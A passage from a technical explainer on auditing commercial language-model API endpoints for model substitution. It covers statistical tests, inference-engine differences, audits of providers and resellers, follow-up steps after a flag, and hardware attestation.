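Documentation is of limited help. When Gao and colleagues audited nine providers in 2024, only two disclosed optimizations that alter the output. Together.ai mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a new prompt resembles an old one.

### The missing space

When Zhu and colleagues audited Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's inference API, the Hamming MMD test flagged it in every trial, RUT in 18.8% of trials and the KS baseline in none. The difference came from a leading space, which the reference model's responses included and the API left out, and not from the model itself.

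The test compared characters position by position, so a single missing space at the start would leave " the cat sat" and "the cat sat" with no matches. When the researchers restored the space, the test's flag rate fell from 100% to 21.1%, not far above the 13.8% it had reached when the unmodified model ran on a different graphics card.

RUT was probably less affected because a missing space may change the first token but doesn't misalign the rest.

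The Hamming test correctly detected a difference between the API's text and the reference model's, but the difference was a missing space, which no customer would call a substitution. An auditor can avoid this mistake by stripping spaces from both ends of every response, and can catch similar ones by reading a few pairs of responses before trusting a p-value.

### Whether a test should react to decoding settings

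Changes in decoding settings are easy to detect. Gao and colleagues used a reference generated at a temperature of 1. For all three models they tried, their test flagged every sample generated at 0.5 and at least 97% of those generated at 1.5. Zhu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B to compare various temperatures and top-p values with their default, a temperature of 0.5 with no top-p truncation. RUT had more power than the Hamming test and the KS baseline on both conversation and mathematics prompts.

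Zhu and colleagues call this sensitivity desirable, because a customer who is allowed to set the temperature should get the one they asked for. That is reasonable if the auditor is checking whether the endpoint follows instructions, but it is a drawback if they want to know which model is running, because a test could flag an endpoint that runs the right model but ignores the setting. Six of the endpoints probed for *API-TAIL* appeared to ignore it.

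Before the main test, an auditor can check whether the endpoint applies the requested temperature. The *API-TAIL* probe sends 20 prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1 and compares the first 16 tokens of the answers. If the endpoint ignores the setting, the auditor can run the reference model at several temperatures. If one of them makes the ranks roughly uniform, the provider's choice of temperature is enough to explain the flag.

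### The same weights on different software

Inference software, also called a backend or an engine, loads a model's weights and generates the text. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 such engines and services and measured how much five popular ones change a model's answers. They ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on each engine and compared the results with those of Hugging Face's Transformers library. They kept the weights, prompts, 16-bit precision and graphics card the same, processed one request at a time, and always picked the most likely token.

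The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B solved 78.5% of them with Transformers but only 61.9% with the Ollama engine. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 84.2% to 74.3%.

Most of this came from hidden defaults. Ollama applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 unless the user changed it, and turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 percentage points. Ollama also added a start-of-text marker to prompts that the researchers had already formatted. Removing this token raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.4 points and Llama's by 8.3. A second engine, LMDeploy, added the same marker for the DeepSeek model, which lowered the model's score by 4.7 points. The three engines without these problems scored within 0.3 points of Transformers on the same questions.

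Smaller differences remain even when the defaults match. Most engines save time by reusing calculations for text that several prompts share. This changes the order in which the graphics card adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens have exactly the same logit, Transformers always picks the one listed first, but LMDeploy's choice depends on which parallel calculation finishes first. Pape and colleagues found no single optimization that consistently raised or lowered scores. The errors built up gradually through the model's layers until a different token ranked first.

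Similar gaps appeared on another graphics card, and also at a temperature of 0.7, so they aren't limited to greedy decoding. The study didn't cover commercial endpoints, where engines also process many customers' requests together. It also didn't run RUT or the Hamming test, so it doesn't show how often an audit would flag a change of engine. An auditor can estimate this by generating "API" responses on a second engine and testing them against the first.

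These honest differences can still harm customers. The success rate of jailbreak attempts on the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. A customer may have good reason to complain about an endpoint that runs the right weights badly.

### Testing against more than one honest configuration

The usual null hypothesis is that the endpoint matches one reference configuration. Under a composite null, it matches at least one configuration on a list the auditor regards as honest. To reject the composite null, the auditor needs evidence against every configuration on the list.

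Gao and colleagues used a list of two for their audit of commercial endpoints, the claimed weights at 32-bit and at 16-bit precision. They tested the endpoint's responses against each reference and flagged it only if both tests rejected:

$$\text{flag if}\quad p_1 < \alpha \ \text{ and }\ p_2 < \alpha$$

This rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ without a correction for running two tests. If the endpoint runs the 16-bit version, the test against the 16-bit reference rejects with probability at most $\alpha$, and the two tests can't both reject more often than that one does. A correction would be necessary if a single rejection were enough to flag the endpoint, because each extra test would add another chance of a false alarm.

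In simulations with $\alpha$ set to 0.01, the rule flagged the two honest versions in at most 4% of trials in 15 of 16 comparisons. In the other comparison, it flagged the 32-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on coding prompts in 10% of trials, so the guarantee didn't hold perfectly.

The rule also reduces the test's statistical power. Detecting a coin that lands heads 70% of the time took roughly 50 tosses when only a fair coin counted as honest. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time also counts as honest, the player needs about 180 tosses to rule out both.

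In Gao and colleagues' character-by-character comparisons on Wikipedia prompts, the power to detect the 4-bit Llama-3 8B fell from 0.38 with one reference to 0.09 with two, partly because $\alpha$ was lowered from 0.05 to 0.01. The rule still caught changes that were very easy to detect, including the 4-bit copies of both 70B models, which it flagged every time.

Two references can't cover all the temperatures, penalties and prompts that honest providers use. *API-TAIL*, an October 2026 preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, extends the list to 16–19 configurations. A list that long makes the choice of statistic critical.

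### How API-TAIL separates a changed setting from a changed model

A lower temperature or a penalty makes all of an endpoint's responses somewhat more or less predictable, while a provider who substitutes another model on one request in ten leaves most responses unchanged and adds a few that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. *API-TAIL* therefore removes the shift shared by the whole batch and counts the responses that still seem unlikely.

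In the first step, the auditor runs each response through the reference model and measures its surprisal, the negative logarithm of each token's probability. Some positions are harder to predict than others, so the auditor subtracts the surprisal that the model itself would produce on average and divides by the standard deviation:

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

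Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, $H_t$ is its expected value (the entropy), $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance, and $T$ is the temperature at which the auditor calculates the probabilities. A typical response from the claimed model scores near 0.

Suppose the model assigns the toy probabilities at every position, at a temperature of 1. The surprisal of each token then has an expected value of 0.83 and a variance of 0.42, so four tokens have an expected total of 3.33 and a standard deviation of 1.30. The response "A A B C" has a total surprisal of 4.63, which is one standard deviation above the expected total. Its score is therefore 1.0, which is unremarkable. The response "C C C C" scores 4.8.

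The second step finds one temperature for the whole batch. The auditor tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. If a provider secretly served the toy model at a temperature of 0.5 and the auditor assumed 1, its 30-token responses would score about −2.3 on average. Fitting the temperature brings that average back to about 0. Without this step, a substitute's response would have to be more than five standard deviations above the average of the other responses to reach a score of 3.

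In the third step, the auditor counts the responses that score above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, only about a quarter of honest 200-response batches would contain any. But penalties and system prompts don't act exactly like a change in temperature, so honest batches can contain several.

In the last step, the auditor sets the threshold. They generate responses from the reference model under every configuration on the list, using other prompts, and simulate 2,000 honest audits per configuration. They then find the count that only 5% of each configuration's audits exceed, and use the largest of these counts as the threshold. As with Gao and colleagues' rule, an endpoint fails only if its result is worse than the limit for every honest configuration.

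The list includes several temperatures and truncation settings, a default system prompt, five combinations of penalties, and two to four versions with 8-bit or 4-bit weights. The resulting thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 odd responses out of 200. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 responses come from the substitute, so roughly 8 of those 20 have to look odd to exceed a threshold of 7.

Fitting the temperature by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical approach, gives more weight to responses with a larger standard deviation. *API-TAIL* weights all responses equally, so fewer honest responses score above 3. Switching to maximum likelihood raised the threshold for one set of long responses from 5 to 10 and reduced power from 0.69 to 0.06.

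The auditor also needs the reference model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. With probabilities for only the top 20 tokens at each position, the test's power on the same long responses was 0.08. A trusted provider that returns 20 logprobs therefore cannot replace a local copy of the weights.

### False alarms on real endpoints

The researchers tested the method on endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, using conversation, coding and mathematics prompts in English and Chinese. One set of requests used a temperature of 0.5 and a limit of 30 tokens. The other used each provider's default settings, as an ordinary customer might, and a limit of 400 tokens.

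The researchers classed 26 of the endpoints as plain and honest. These advertised 16-bit or 8-bit weights or didn't state a precision, didn't document adding a system prompt, and responded to the temperature setting. The researchers used the responses they had collected to simulate 4,000 audits of each endpoint, with 200 requests per audit. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, for a Gemma endpoint with long responses. This is slightly above the 5% calibration target but below the 10% limit they had set.

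The 26 may not all be honest, because the classification relies on what providers say about themselves and on a short probe. If one of them had been substituting a closely related model, its low flag rate would mean that the test had missed the substitution.

The results also depend on which settings the researchers thought to include. They knew from an earlier study that Qwen's own developer applies a presence penalty of about 1.5. When they removed the penalties from the list of settings, the method flagged the developer's endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short responses. With the penalties included, the rate was at most 3.5%. Another provider could still fail the audit if it used a setting that no one had anticipated.

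One endpoint outside the group of 26 is an example of this. Its provider openly adds its own system prompt, and *API-TAIL* flagged the endpoint in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. The list of honest configurations included a default system prompt, but evidently not one similar enough to this provider's. An auditor who accepts this prompt and can get its text could add it to the list, but one looking for hidden instructions would want the endpoint flagged.

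### Power against partial substitution

To measure power, the researchers mixed real responses from other models into responses they had generated locally with the claimed model. The table shows how often the method detected 10% substitution with 200 requests.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
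| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (related model) | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B (related model) | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The researchers treated the previous Qwen release from the outside provider and the related Gemma model as the main substitutes. The power to detect them ranged from 0.33 to 1.00. Models from another family were the easiest to detect. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised power against the outside provider's copy of the previous release from 0.33 to 0.62 on short responses and from 0.69 to 0.93 on long ones.

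The developer's own copy of that release is an exception. On long responses, the method detected it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a substitution rate of 25%. At those settings, the method usually caught the outside provider's model of the same name. The preprint doesn't explain the difference. The developer's default settings may make the older model's text more predictable, in which case few of its responses would score above 3.

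If so, a dishonest provider could hide a substitute by serving it at a low temperature, since the method counts responses that are too surprising but not those that are too predictable. The researchers didn't test this. They also didn't test substitution rates above 25%, so it isn't clear how well the method detects complete replacement. When every response comes from the substitute, the fitted temperature could absorb part of the difference. A test with a single reference may work better in that case.

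### Why RUT and the Hamming test scored zero

The researchers also calibrated RUT and the Hamming MMD test on the same list of honest configurations, again using short responses. Both tests had a power of 0.00 against 10% substitution by the main substitutes. In a separate check on Qwen, with ten responses per prompt and a temperature of 1, the Hamming test also had a power of 0.00 at substitution rates of up to 25%.

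The calibration explains these zeros better than any general weakness in the tests. RUT is very sensitive to changes in temperature, and the list includes honest configurations at 0.7 and 1.0, while the reference responses use 0.5. A threshold that clears all of these is too high for a small share of substituted responses to reach. *API-TAIL* fits the temperature first, so the same configurations barely raise its threshold. When the researchers skipped that step and assumed a temperature of 1, its power also fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and response length.

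*API-TAIL* used its own adaptations of RUT and the Hamming test, and the comparison may have been harder on them than a real audit would be. The 26 plain endpoints had all passed a check that they respond to the temperature setting. After such a check, an auditor using RUT could reasonably drop the other temperatures from the list, which would lower the threshold, or fit a temperature first and generate the reference responses at that value. *API-TAIL* tried neither, so the zeros don't show how RUT would perform with a calibration designed for it.

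### Deciding whether quantization counts

*API-TAIL*'s list of honest configurations includes 8-bit (FP8) and 4-bit (INT4) weights, so the method isn't built to detect quantization. On short responses, it flagged each of the eight openly 4-bit endpoints in at most 1.3% of audits. An endpoint with 4-bit weights would count as different from the claimed model under Gao and colleagues' composite null, so the two methods can disagree about the same endpoint without either being wrong.

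| Difference from the released model | Gao and colleagues' composite null | *API-TAIL*'s composite null |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit instead of 32-bit weights | Honest | Honest |
| 8-bit or 4-bit weights | Substitution | Honest |
| Another temperature or a penalty | Substitution | Honest if similar to a listed setting |
| Another model | Substitution | Substitution |

The right definition depends on what the provider promised, so statistics can't settle it. A customer who pays extra for an endpoint advertised as 16-bit should leave quantized copies off the list. If the provider advertises 8-bit weights, the list should include an 8-bit copy but not a 4-bit one. Many providers don't state a precision, and then the auditor has to choose a standard and state it.

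Removing quantized copies from its list probably wouldn't make *API-TAIL* a good test for quantization, because rounding changes every response only slightly, while the method removes shared shifts and counts odd responses. An auditor who treats quantization as substitution needs a test that adds up small differences, such as RUT, and must also match the provider's decoding settings as closely as possible.

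An auditor can also ask both questions with one statistic, using a short list of configurations that match the provider's promises and a longer list of every configuration an honest provider might use. An endpoint that fails against the short list but passes against the long one may be running the right model in a way the customer didn't agree to. If it fails against both, a different model becomes a more likely explanation. The threshold for the long list can't be lower than the one for the short list, so using both lists doesn't raise the false-alarm rate for an endpoint that keeps its promises.

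The auditor should write down these lists before collecting any responses. An auditor who chooses the configurations after seeing the results can clear almost any endpoint by adding one that explains its results, or fail an honest endpoint by removing the one that does.

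## Auditing live services and judging the result

Researchers have run these tests on commercial endpoints since 2024 and have flagged many of them. A flag is evidence that an endpoint's text differs from the reference. How much more an auditor can conclude depends on the audit's design, how common substitution is, and what the auditor does next.

### Open models at commercial providers

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the Hamming MMD test on 31 endpoints for four Llama models, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 and 3.1. They passed any endpoint that matched the published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and flagged 11 of the 31.

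| Provider | Endpoints tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together.ai | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

These flags are very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers tested ten samples from each endpoint at a significance level of 0.01, and failed the endpoint only if at least half of the tests rejected. If the ten tests were independent and each had a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest endpoint would fail about once in 40 million audits. Even at a 10% rate, the worst in their simulations of honest endpoints, it would fail about once in 600. A more plausible innocent explanation is that the endpoint used a legitimate setting that neither reference copy used.

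The same rule makes a pass less reassuring. On Wikipedia prompts, each test has a power of only 0.09 against a 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, so the copy would fail five or more of ten independent tests in about one in 1,000 audits. Together.ai passed on all four models, although it disclosed that it used quantization. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded the company. The paper discloses this and states that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

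The choice of prompts also mattered. Three of the 11 flagged endpoints passed on Wikipedia prompts and failed only on coding or chat prompts. The researchers used coding and chat prompts only on the 8B models, so they may have missed similar differences in the 70B models.

Some endpoints were further from the reference weights than a different language model would have been, but a large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On coding problems, the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

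Running all three sets of prompts cost less than two cents on Fireworks' Llama 3 8B. The most expensive single set cost $0.93, on Azure's Llama 3 70B.

Zhu and colleagues audited four endpoints for smaller models in 2025, including the Mistral endpoint with the missing space. The table shows how often each test flagged the two Llama endpoints and the Gemma endpoint, and how often it flagged the same models when the researchers ran them on a second type of graphics card.

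| Model | Where it ran | RUT | Hamming MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Second graphics card | 0.094 | 0.142 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Nebius | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Novita | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Second graphics card | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Nebius | 0.312 | 0.432 |

Almost every audit flagged both Llama endpoints, so those results are clear. The Gemma result is harder to interpret. The researchers count only a flag rate above 0.5 as a significant deviation, so they list Gemma at Nebius as showing no significant difference. But RUT flagged that endpoint five times as often as it flagged the same model on the second graphics card, a gap too large to be noise in 500 trials. The endpoint probably did differ a little from the reference, and the cause could be anything from different serving software to light quantization.

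A customer who ran one RUT audit on that endpoint would have had a 31% chance of flagging it, and two customers who each ran one independently would have had a 43% chance of getting different results. Ten audits would have been more informative. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest endpoint is flagged in three or more of ten audits only about 1% of the time, while an endpoint with a 31.2% flag rate is flagged that often about 65% of the time.

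### Changes over time

An endpoint may change after it passes an audit. Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking, which compares an endpoint's token probabilities with its own earlier ones, to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They sent each endpoint a request every hour and collected over 1.7 million responses.

They could not know when a provider had made a change, so they used strict criteria. Every hour, they compared two consecutive windows of 24 responses. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and the logprobs had moved by more than 1 on average. A move of 1 multiplies or divides a token's probability by about 2.7. The method could detect much smaller changes in the laboratory, but these would have gone unreported in the audit.

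Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints across seven providers, an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year. The researchers found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints, where the average rate would have produced about six.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The sample partly explains this, since roughly four in five of the monitored endpoints belonged to providers that mainly serve open models. The researchers find the result notable because customers might expect a published model to stay the same.

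Some of the changes may have been trivial. On one endpoint at the provider Chutes, the names of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. On Crusoe's endpoint for DeepSeek R1, a different token became the most likely one. Neither observation shows whether the provider replaced the weights.

### Resellers of closed models

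The evidence of outright replacement is strongest for unofficial resellers, which *Real Money, Fake Models* calls shadow APIs. They sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini using their own credentials, don't document where the requests go, and operate in places where the official service is unavailable. The researchers found 17 of these services by searching the code behind academic papers, and 187 papers had used at least one.

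From September to December 2025, they audited three of the resellers, labelled A, E and H, on eight models each. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, and took the developers' official endpoints as the baseline. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Resellers |
|---|---|---|
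| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Another DeepSeek-V3 release | A |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |

Six of the 11 matches point to a smaller or less capable model, as one would expect if a reseller were cutting costs. Two point to a larger sibling of the advertised model, which cost-cutting is unlikely to explain. The other three point to a newer Gemini or another release of the same DeepSeek model. Some of these matches could result from fingerprinting errors or careless routing.

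To measure LLMmap's error rates, the researchers built six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine endpoints 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one false mismatch on average, so such errors can't account for 11 mismatches. But the experiment covered only three advertised models, and all its substitutes were models LLMmap had been set up to recognize.

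The GPT-5 result shows why that matters. Reseller A's responses had a distance of 20.9 from the GLM-4-9B fingerprint and reseller E's had 23.5, while the official GPT-5 endpoint was only 13.1 from its own fingerprint. Both resellers scored within 8 percentage points of official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, competition mathematics problems that should be very hard for a model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the advertised model on standard tests. It seems at least as likely that the resellers were running some stronger model missing from the fingerprint library, and that GLM-4-9B was only the nearest entry.

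A service can also have the correct fingerprint and still perform badly. All three resellers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, compared with 84% on the official endpoint. The researchers guess that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short.

A substitute model can also score close to the official one on a benchmark. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini at reseller H, and it scored 42.9% on the GPQA science questions, against 44.6% for the official GPT-4o-mini. A customer who checked only that benchmark would not have noticed the substitution. The gap was larger on AIME, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

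The researchers also used the Hamming MMD test to compare the 24 reseller endpoints with the official ones. It flagged 11 on AIME prompts and 16 on GPQA prompts. Its miss rate on the six known endpoints was 19%, higher than LLMmap's.

These figures describe three resellers, which the researchers chose partly for their popularity, and don't extend to the other 14. The paper calls a mismatch between the advertised name and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", but states that the phrase does not establish the operator's intent. A reseller's own supplier may have lied to it about the model.

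### How often a flag is right

A customer holding a flag wants to know the chance that the flagged endpoint is really substituting. That depends not only on the test's power and false-alarm rate but also on how common substitution is. If a share $\pi$ of endpoints substitute, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 endpoints substitute. This 10% is an assumption, since nobody knows the true figure.

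| Power | α | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 45 | 10% |

With a test that has a power of 0.90 at the usual 5% significance level, a third of the flagged endpoints are honest. Lowering the level to 1% removes most of these false positives, but keeping the same power then takes about 40% more requests.

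The last row roughly describes an auditor who uses RUT to look for 8-bit copies of Mistral or Gemma. Ten percent of the flagged endpoints are substituting, the same share as among all endpoints, so neither a flag nor a pass gives the auditor information about substitution. With the test in the first row, only about 1% of the endpoints that pass are substituting.

The reliability of a flag depends as much on which providers the auditor tests as on the test itself. If half of a group of resellers substitute models, 95% of the flags from the test in the first row are correct, but if 1% of a group of established providers do, only 15% of the flags are correct.

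Auditing many endpoints at once makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who tests 31 honest endpoints at the 5% level will flag 1.55 of them on average, and has an 80% chance of flagging at least one. To keep that chance at 5%, each test needs a significance level of about 0.0016. A test that gets its p-value by shuffling the samples between groups then needs more than 600 shuffles. With 500, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002, if the original grouping is counted along with the shuffled ones.

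Repeated monitoring has the same effect. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends light daily checks because resellers may switch models without notice. If each check had an independent 5% false-alarm rate, an honest endpoint would have a 79% chance of failing at least once in a month. The auditor needs either a much stricter daily threshold or a method such as the betting test of Richter and colleagues, whose overall false-alarm rate doesn't rise with repeated checks.

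### Following up a flag

A flag justifies a statement such as "on these dates, with these prompts and settings, the endpoint's responses differed from those of our reference copy". Concluding that the provider replaced the model requires further checks, and it makes sense to start with the easiest ones.

1. Repeat the audit with fresh prompts and fresh reference responses, having decided in advance how many repeats to run and how many must flag. In the first row of the table, a second independent audit would flag 81 of the 90 substituting endpoints again but only about two of the 45 honest ones, raising the share of correct flags from 67% to 97%.
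2. Check the decoding settings and the formatting. Repetition doesn't help with these, because a missing space or an ignored temperature setting will cause a flag every time. The auditor should read some responses side by side, compare the reported token counts with the expected ones, and rerun the test against the other configurations on the list of honest ones.
3. Test the reference copy. If the same weights on another machine also fail, or if every provider of the model fails in the same way, the fault may lie with the auditor's own setup.
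4. Look for a specific alternative, for instance by comparing the responses with those of a quantized copy or a smaller sibling. An endpoint that fails against the claimed model and passes against the 4-bit copy gives the auditor a much more precise question to ask.
5. Ask the provider which weights, precision, software and system prompt it used on the dates of the audit.

An auditor should finish collecting responses, and store them with their dates, settings and metadata, before contacting the provider. *Real Money, Fake Models* didn't contact the resellers during its audit, because doing so could have changed how the endpoints behaved.

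Asking a provider may not confirm or rule out a suspected change. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about suspected changes in June and July 2025, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

How far a customer should investigate a flagged endpoint depends on what they want to do with the result. *Real Money, Fake Models* proposes a screening procedure that combines fingerprinting, the Hamming test, repeated benchmark runs and a check of the company's registration, and advises avoiding any endpoint that fails any stage. With the error rates from the six known endpoints, an honest endpoint would fail at least one of the first two stages about 7.5% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. That rate is acceptable for a customer who can buy elsewhere, but a public accusation would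 need stronger evidence.

### Whether testing from outside is enough

Cai and colleagues argue that tests on text need many requests and still miss subtle substitutions, which fits the results for 8-bit copies. They think providers should use special hardware to prove which model they are running.

The first version of their paper, from April 2025, treated logprob analysis as a stronger method whose main drawback was that few providers allow it. The September 2025 revision instead concludes that such methods are "defeated by inherent inference nondeterminism" on production systems.

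That is hard to reconcile with the monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues, whose measurements had the same noise. The logprobs that GPT-4.1 returned for the prompt "x" fluctuated around a steady average over two weeks. If the noise in one request has a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 100 independent requests reduces it to 0.01.

Separating random noise from a constant offset makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Suppose the provider's graphics cards shift a logprob by 0.05 compared with the auditor's. Averaging won't remove that shift, so an auditor comparing the endpoint with a local copy may mistake it for quantization. An auditor comparing the endpoint's current logprobs with its earlier ones avoids this problem because both contain the shift. Logprobs can therefore be very good evidence that an endpoint has changed, but much weaker evidence about which weights it runs.

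### How hardware attestation works

Cai and colleagues recommend hardware called a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter while it runs. Intel and AMD build them into server processors, and Nvidia has offered one on its data-center graphics cards since the H100. A provider could use one to prove what it is running, a process called remote attestation.

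1. As the sealed environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the serving software. A hash is a short string of digits that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. The software then computes a hash of the model's weights as it loads them.
2. The customer sends a random number. The hardware returns a report containing the hashes and that number, signed with a key that only the chip holds. The random number stops the provider from sending an old report.
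3. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the published weights and software.
4. The report also contains an encryption key that the sealed environment created. The customer uses it to encrypt requests, so that only the software in the report can read and answer them.

Quantizing a model, fine-tuning it for one step or adding a backdoor changes its hash. Attestation can therefore catch these changes, which text-only audits miss, without statistical tests or false alarms from sampling.

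Confidential computing slows a model only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests and almost none for large models and long texts. Most of the slowdown came from moving data between the main processor and the graphics card. To use confidential computing, the provider has to buy suitable hardware and adapt its software.

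Purely mathematical proofs don't need special chips but are far slower. Gao and colleagues cite a method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model, and Chauvin and colleagues cite one that takes several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

Attestation leaves several things unproved. The hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, the chat template or the sampling settings, so the customer needs assurance that the attested software keeps these constant too. Someone also has to read that software, because a hash identifies the running program but doesn't show that it behaves correctly. An engine with an unwanted repetition penalty would still pass attestation. For a closed model, outsiders have no published weights to compare the hash with. They can check that the hash stays the same, but they have to trust the developer about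 which model it belongs to.

The proof also covers only requests sent over the attested connection. A provider could offer that connection to auditors and serve other customers from ordinary machines, unless those customers check the proof themselves.

Finally, the customer has to trust the chip. This is a strong assumption because the provider being audited owns the machine and can open it. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from recent Intel processors using a device attached to the server's memory. Someone with such a key can forge the chip's reports.

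### Why audits without consent still matter

Attestation requires the provider's agreement, and providers with something to hide have the least reason to agree. Sharing a random seed, which made Token-DiFR so efficient at detecting quantized copies, has the same limitation. An ordinary audit needs only an API key, a few dollars and a computer that can run the reference model. The 2024 Llama audit, for example, didn't need approval from any of the providers it tested.

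Auditing a service's text output also tests what customers receive. A wrong chat template or a hidden system prompt can degrade the answers of a model whose weights are genuine, and comparing responses can detect this even if nobody has listed the possible faults in advance.

Providers can still make outside testing harder. On 24 September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This ended one-token requests there, but not on OpenAI's own API. A provider can also exempt requests it recognizes as audits from the changes they are meant to detect. Attestation over each customer's own connection avoids this weakness.

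A large customer can combine attestation with text audits by requiring attestation in the contract and running occasional audits to catch faults outside the attested software. Someone buying GPT-5 from a reseller can't get attestation from the reseller, which doesn't have the weights or run the machine. Only the developer can supply that proof. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends that developers offer a simple service for checking a model's identity. A developer could go further and sign each response, and resellers could pass the signature on with the text.
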